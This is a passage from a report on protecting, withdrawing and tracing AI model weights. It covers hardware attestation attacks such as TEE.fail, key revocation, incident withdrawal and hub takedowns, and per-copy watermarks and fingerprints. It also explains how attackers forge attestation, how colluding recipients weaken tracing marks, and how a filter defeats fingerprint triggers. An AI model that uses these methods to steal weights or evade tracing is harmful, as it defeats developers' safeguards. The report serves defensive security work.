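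Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both have reason to show that protection adds little overhead. Asad and Grunseid do publish their unfavourable results as well as the good ones. Neither set of tests examined whether the protection works.

### Physical attacks on attestation

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the processors that confidential computing relies on. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail (The Hacker News, 2025) worked on the newer DDR5.

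In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts with ordinary soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The *TEE.fail* attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

The attack exploits a design choice in current server processors, which always encrypt the same data at the same memory location to the same result. The researchers could work out secrets by watching for repeats, without breaking the encryption itself. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the result with every write but could cover only 512 MB of memory, while the newer method covers up to a terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend of manufacturers giving up resistance to physical attacks to keep the slowdown very low.

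The attack exposed secrets in protected memory, including the keys that sign attestation statements, so attestation was no longer reliable. With an extracted key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false statement that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the processor's attestation, so they could also run GPU programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. The Intel machines they attacked were fully updated, so a policy that requires the latest updates would not have excluded those machines.

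None of the demonstrations they describe extracted a commercial model's weights, but a key service that accepts a forged statement would send the key to a program that can save the weights to disk.

Intel and AMD replied that their products' protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, so they expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future.

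Attackers do not always need physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the root secret behind their attestation. A supplier may need to stop accepting a whole generation of processors at short notice, and its contracts should allow for that.

### When the recipient owns the machine

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a public cloud. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in a tightly guarded data centre are harder to attack this way, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. A customer who rents a server there never touches it, and the cloud company would risk its business if its staff tampered with one.

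When the hardware is on the recipient's premises, the person the supplier wants to keep out has physical access to it, controls its operating system and can spend as long as they like attacking it. The equipment needed for an attack costs less than $1,000, while the weights may have cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

The usual defence is to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe services that accept only processors known to be in secure locations. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) describes a related approach by Apple, which runs some of its AI services on Google's servers and keeps a permanent ledger of every machine it trusts there. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so one extracted key would not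 be enough.

These checks help less with a server in the recipient's own building. The supplier can use a ledger to confirm that a request comes from the machine it delivered, but not that nobody has opened the machine since. It can add tamper-evident seals, inspections and a contract with penalties, which work best against an organisation that has a reputation and assets to lose. A regulated bank would risk a lot by tampering with the server to extract a model it can already use, but a government that wanted the weights for its own laboratories might not be deterred by the contract.

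Encrypted delivery to a recipient's premises is still much safer than sending an ordinary file. An employee can't copy the weights to a memory stick on impulse, and a hacker who breaks in over the internet gets only an encrypted file unless they find a flaw in the protected software. Theft would usually require a deliberate attack by someone with technical skill and access to the server.

### Key expiry and revocation

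A supplier can withdraw access by telling its key service to refuse further requests. The effect depends on what the recipient has at that moment:

| What the recipient has | Effect of withdrawing the key |
|---|---|
| An encrypted copy that is not running | It cannot start again, provided nobody has kept the key |
| A running model that was checked only at startup | None until the next restart |
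| A running model that has to renew its permission | It stops when the current permission expires |
| Weights already extracted from protected memory | None |

The second row is common, since NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. To stop a running model, the supplier has to build expiry into the approved software. The program can request permission from the key service at intervals and erase the weights from memory if it gets no response. The recipient can't remove this feature without changing the measurement.

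The length of each permission is a compromise between withdrawing access quickly and tolerating lost connections. With a 24-hour permission, a model may run for almost a day after the supplier withdraws access, and it will stop if it can't reach the key service for more than a day. A hospital would not accept a short interval without a very reliable connection. An isolated machine needs a long interval and a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

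Some customers want independence from the supplier. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reports that Google plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service run by local partners, mainly for European customers. The partner can keep the system running for up to 12 months without contact with Google and can refuse updates. Google has not given a date for Gemini on the service. If withdrawal depended on a message from Google, it might take a year to take effect. A European ministry that fears an American order to cut off its access would see that delay as an advantage.

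Expiry has no effect on weights that someone has already extracted. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't prove the hardware produced it, because someone may have extracted the signing key. An attacker with the signing key could keep obtaining decryption keys for new versions until the supplier noticed and blocked that machine. Encrypting each version with a different key at least prevents a stolen decryption key from opening later versions.

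### Cost and trust compared with an API

Offering a model through an API is safer for the supplier than sending encrypted weights, but it normally lets the supplier read customers' data. GitLab (2026), which sells software to companies worried about this, points out that only a contract protects the source code customers send to a public AI service.

A supplier can remove much of that concern without sending out the weights by running the model in a TEE in its own or a rented data centre. The customer's software checks the attestation before sending anything, so the prompt is readable only inside the protected machine. Apple's service works on this principle, and GitLab now supports a similar one called Privatemode.

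| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | What the supplier relies on to protect the weights | How soon the supplier can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The supplier | Its own security | At once |
| API with attestation | Nobody outside the protected machine | Its own security, or its host's | At once |
| Encrypted weights in a guarded cloud | Nobody outside the protected machine | The chip makers and the cloud company's guards | At the next start or renewal |
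| Encrypted weights on the recipient's premises | The recipient | The chip makers and the recipient's honesty | At the next start or renewal |

An API is also cheaper for light or irregular use, because the customer pays only for what it uses. Cirrascale's smallest offer is a whole eight-GPU server, although Driggers said that customers could pay per user, per token or a flat fee for the machine. Suppose the flat fee is $30,000 a month and an API costs $5 per million tokens, both figures chosen for illustration. The two cost the same at:

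30,000 ÷ 5 = 6,000 million tokens a month

6,000,000,000 ÷ (30 × 86,400) = about 2,300 tokens a second

An eight-GPU server in Asad and Grunseid's tests produced about 5,700 tokens a second with protection on, while serving 128 requests at once. A similar appliance would have to run at about 40% of capacity day and night to match the API's price, not counting electricity and staff. Few organisations have such steady demand, so most buyers will probably choose an appliance for control over their data rather than to save money.

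An API with attestation gives many of those buyers what they need at less risk to the developer. The exceptions are customers that must work offline, such as military bases, and those whose regulators require data to stay on their own premises. Developers can reasonably reserve on-premises delivery for these customers, and withhold any model whose theft they could not tolerate.

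## Withdrawing an artifact and tracing a leaked copy

An organisation that has copied model files to its own machines has to find those copies before it can withdraw them, whereas a supplier that offers its model only through an API can switch it off. Once the files reach outsiders, withdrawing them depends largely on other people's cooperation.

### Withdrawal inside the organisation

An organisation may withdraw an approved artifact because it contains malware, reveals customers' names or has a licence that forbids the use. The steps are much the same:

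1. Find every use. Search the pull log, caches, servers and laptops for the digest, and search the bills of materials for anything built from the artifact.
2. Block new pulls and starts by making the registry and the admission check refuse the digest.
3. Stop the running copies, saving their logs first if the artifact may be malicious.
4. Clear the caches, but keep one copy in a locked quarantine for investigators.
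5. Rotate exposed credentials, which means cancelling every password and key the artifact could have read and issuing new ones.
6. Rebuild whatever depended on the artifact.
7. Record what the team searched, found and removed, and when.

The block takes minutes and the search may take days, so the team should start both at once.

Blocking one digest does little good while the attacker can still publish others. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen credentials in March 2026 to publish malicious versions of the vulnerability scanner Trivy on Docker Hub. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, deleted the first malicious image within four hours. Five hours after that, the attackers pointed the tag "latest" at malicious content again, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions.

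Docker listed the three bad digests and told users to look for them in local image stores, registry mirrors and the caches of internal registries. Anyone who found one had to assume that the malware had stolen the credentials on that machine. If Trivy had been run with access to the program that controls all of a machine's containers, Docker advised treating the whole machine as compromised. It also recommended cancelling all the old credentials together before issuing new ones, because an intruder with one working key may be able to get back in. The damage can continue after a removal. The poisoned LiteLLM packages, which LiteLLM links to Trivy, appeared the day after Aqua Security deleted the last bad images.

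### Why deletion from the registry is not enough

Deleting an artifact from the registry stops only downloads from that registry. A server that already has the weights in memory keeps answering requests, and a machine with a stored copy of a container image can often start it again without contacting the registry. If the registry is a proxy for a public hub, deletion may not even stop downloads, because the next request makes the proxy fetch the file from the hub again. The registry therefore needs a rule that blocks requests for the artifact.

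Derived copies are harder to find because they have different digests. A quantized version, a merged model and an image built on a bad base image may all contain the fault, but a search for the original digest finds none of them. The security company Binarly (2025) found more than 35 images on Docker Hub that still contained a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, 17 months after engineers discovered the backdoor in March 2024. Some of the images were infected only because they were built on infected ones. Binarly checked only a small part of Docker Hub and only images based on Debian Linux, so the full number is probably higher.

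Twelve of the images came from Debian, whose maintainers told Binarly they had deliberately left them available as "a historical curiosity" (The Hacker News, 2025). An automated build that references one of these images will still install it.

To find derived copies, the team can search the bills of materials and training records for the withdrawn artifact. If the artifact is a base model, the team also has to withdraw any adapters for it.

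The final record should list the machines the search could not reach. A laptop that was switched off during the search may reconnect a month later with the bad model still on its drive, so the team should keep checking for the model's digest in its regular file searches.

### One bad model on 40 servers

Suppose a company learns at 9:00 that a 140 GB model running on 40 servers is faulty and decides to go back to an earlier version of the same size. The figures are illustrative.

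By 9:10 the registry and the admission check block the model, but 40 copies are still running. The pull log lists 30 of the servers running it, and the team stops the model on those at 9:30. The other ten are not in the log because an engineer had copied the model to them from a shared folder, and a file search finds them only at 12:30.

The registry can send out 1.25 GB a second in total. Copying the earlier version takes:

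30 × 140 ÷ 1.25 = 3,360 seconds, or 56 minutes

10 × 140 ÷ 1.25 = 1,120 seconds, or 19 minutes

Loading and testing take another 30 minutes for each group.

| Stage | 30 servers in the log | 10 servers not in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Block new pulls and starts | 9:10 | 9:10 |
| Find and stop the running copies | 9:30 | 12:30 |
| Replace the model and resume service | 10:56 | 13:19 |

The faulty model's running time after the alarm, added up over all the servers, is:

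30 × 0.5 hours + 10 × 3.5 hours = 50 server-hours

The ten unlisted servers account for 35 of those hours. With a complete inventory, the team could have stopped all 40 servers at 9:30, for a total of 20 server-hours. A faster network would have shortened the outage without reducing the exposure. A company should therefore time the three stages separately when it practises a withdrawal. On Brandes's revocation scale, the central block alone scores 2 out of 3.

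### What hub removals have achieved

An organisation can ask a hub to remove files someone else has uploaded. The best evidence on how well this works comes from image models, particularly those used to make sexual images of real people without consent.

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, announced a ban on models of real people. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute expected all 35,000 deepfake models in its study to disappear from the site. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But Civitai users had organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

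The uploaders chose names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not find the copies. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its name, old address or SHA-256 digest, and linked them to the copy. Hubs could use the same digests to refuse uploads of files that another hub has banned, though this would stop only exact copies.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 23,947 image models across eight hubs that their developers advertised for uses the hubs prohibit or restrict. About 41% were mirrored from another hub. Most of those were on CivArchive, a site that indexes models from many hubs and publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 harmful models on CivArchive, people could still download 997 (12%) that Civitai had already removed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a much higher proportion, 63%, among models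 that 4chan users shared through one archive.

Both studies started from models that were still available, so neither percentage measures the chance that a removed model survives. To measure it, researchers would have to list the files a hub removes and search for each one at regular intervals. Nobody seems to have published such a study, so there are no reliable figures for how long mirrors and derivatives last.

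CivArchive relies heavily on Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could remove the repositories, but it depends largely on users' reports, and about 80% of the repositories had no description telling users what they contained.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose developers had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed versions. One of those accounts, with 936 of them, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs argues that copies persist elsewhere but did not trace them to confirm this. The counts are approximate because 10a Labs sorted the models with a single language model and did not check the results by hand.

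This concentration suggests that hubs could reduce supply more by acting against a few prolific accounts than by removing originals one at a time. The effect might not last, since compressing a model is routine work that others could take over. Deleting an original does not remove the models derived from it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models on Hugging Face had been deleted, although the records of later models still pointed to them.

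Hubs also remove models inconsistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of the open model GLM-5.3 marketed for "offensive cyber". Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, including some from the same creator, and the company did not explain why. A model disabled on one hub may also remain available on another. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five poisoned models malspark had found, a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another public hub, with its harmful template intact.

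Removing models from one site may push some sharing to another. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users briefly shared more models and related files in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's removals. The timing is consistent with such a shift but does not prove that the removals caused the increase.

### Download logs and marks in each copy

A developer that finds its weights online can use the download log to identify which accounts pulled that version before the leak. If those accounts all received the same file, the developer cannot use the log to narrow the list of suspects further.

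The developer can instead put a different mark in each recipient's copy, like the watermark that Mistral's chief executive said was in Miqu. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of a film distributor that makes small changes to certain scenes, in a different combination for each reviewer, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the reviewer who received it. To mark a copy of a language model, the developer can train it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Each marked copy has its own digest and needs its own signature.

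*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving each mark to a random selection of copies. Suppose a developer creates 1,000 marks and puts a random half of them in each copy. It later finds a leaked model, asks all 1,000 questions and gets about 500 marked answers. The recipient of that copy had all 500 of those marks. Any other recipient had about half of them:

expected matches = 500 × ½ = 250

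typical variation = √(500 × ½ × ½) = 11

An innocent recipient has practically no chance of matching all 500.

Recipients can make tracing harder by working together. If two of them run both copies and hide any answer on which the copies differ, only the marks in both copies remain, about 250. Both culprits still match all of these, and anyone else matches about 125. But each extra partner halves the number of marks left:

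marks remaining = 1,000 ÷ 2ᵏ, for k partners

Eight partners would leave about four marks, and an innocent recipient would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four. For 2,048 copies, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* gives a calculated minimum of 500 marks per copy, on average, to resist recipients who work together. Running every copy for every question multiplies the partners' computing bill, so only small groups are likely to find it worthwhile, according to the paper.

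Partners can avoid that drawback by averaging their weights into a single model. *BlackCATT* (2026) tested this in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model together, and found that simple marks for each recipient were not enough to trace the leak. Its own marks, designed with averaging in mind, did better. It also notes that a participant could leak a copy from earlier in training, which would be less capable but have weaker marks.

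*ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that proving who owns a model, identifying which recipient leaked it and surviving later changes to it are separate abilities. A developer should ask a watermarking vendor which of these its product has, because a mark that is the same in every copy can show that a leaked model belongs to the developer but not which recipient leaked it.

### Recognising a model after someone changes it

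Someone who runs a service on leaked weights may rename the model and keep the file private. Investigators can look for a model fingerprint, a pattern in the service's answers that identifies the original model. If they obtain the file, they can also compare its weights or internal activity with the original's. Most recent results come from researchers testing their own methods.

Fine-tuning destroys some fingerprints. In tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), two passes of light fine-tuning completely erased an earlier fingerprint called Chain&Hash, while KinGuard's own fingerprint survived better than the others. Most of the fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two methods of comparing weights directly gave clearly lower similarity scores for some heavily fine-tuned models. Its own method,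 based on how the model processes text internally, gave all of them scores close to the maximum.

Compression seems to do less damage. Using only models' answers, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) recognised 87.5% of quantized versions of Llama 3 8B and 96.9% of those of a Mistral model. After further training, the rates were 94.4% and 88.3%. The method also recognised 64 of 70 models that people had made by merging Llama 3 8B with others. In KinGuard's merging tests, the KinGuard fingerprint remained detectable almost every time, while two older fingerprints quickly disappeared.

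These tests mostly cover changes that users make for ordinary reasons, but a thief who knows about fingerprints can try to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) attacked MergePrint, a method that uses strange-looking questions as triggers. The attack used a small language model to block unnatural questions, which defeated the fingerprint every time without making the main model less useful. It works only on a service the thief controls, because investigators who have the model file can run it without the filter.

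### False accusations

A fingerprint can also point to an innocent company. In the Mistral test with quantized models, the answer-based method wrongly flagged 0.6% of unrelated models. Suppose an investigator uses it on 5,000 models, five of which are really copies:

true matches = 5 × 0.969 = about 5

false matches = 4,995 × 0.006 = about 30

Only about one in seven flagged models would be a copy. *LiteGuard* (2026) notes that every method of checking ownership risks false matches, and that a stricter threshold reduces them but misses more real copies. It recommends treating a match as preliminary evidence.

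Comparing weights can also mislead. On 1 January 2026, Ko, the head of a South Korean AI company, claimed that a rival, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he had found 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters, which rescale numbers as they pass through the model. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days, with a technical verification and a public apology.

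High similarity between such parameters is weaker evidence than it sounds. Developers often start them at 1, and many stay fairly close to it. Take two made-up lists, (1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 0.8). They tend to differ from 1 in opposite directions, but a common measure called cosine similarity still gives:

4.04 ÷ √(4.29 × 4.10) = 0.96

An investigator should therefore also compare the suspect with several unrelated models to learn how much similarity is normal. *DistDNA* (2026) adds that the real source may be missing from the comparison, which would make the closest match wrong. It calls for supporting documents or evidence from the weights, a statement of uncertainty, and a way for the accused to contest the result. Upstage could clear itself quickly because it had kept its training records, which is a good reason for any developer to keep them.

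### What to do after the weights are out

The prospect of being traced may deter recipients from leaking a file, and a trace can show whom to hold responsible, but it does not recover the leaked copy. The developer can stop sending new versions to the recipient it traced and, if it delivers encrypted weights, refuse to renew that recipient's keys. These steps protect later models and any copies that still depend on the key service.

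The developer should quickly notify the people the leak puts at risk. They may include makers of software the model can attack, people whose private data it may reveal, and other recipients, who should check their own systems for a break-in. California's reporting duty may apply too late to help them, so a developer should decide before any leak whom to notify. Docker's notice about Trivy is a useful example because it gave the exact period of exposure, the affected versions and the last clean one. A notice about leaked weights should also describe what the model can do without its safeguards.

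Legal action works best against a recipient who signed a contract and has assets to lose. The developer can seek damages, demand deletion and ask a court to order identifiable companies to stop hosting the files. Trade-secret law in many countries protects only owners who took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so access logs, contracts and a prompt response help the developer's case.

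Defenders can also prepare for the model's known abilities. Stokel-Walker reports a test that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. GLM-5.3's developer had released it openly, but defenders face much the same problem with a leaked model. An attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability:

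1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72%

This is only a rough guide, because the model may succeed easily with some flaws and never with others. Even so, a 12% success rate is a good reason to install browser updates sooner. The developer of a leaked model can also use its own copy to look for flaws in widely used software and report them to the maintainers. The developer knows the model better than a thief does and usually has more computing power, so it may find many flaws first.
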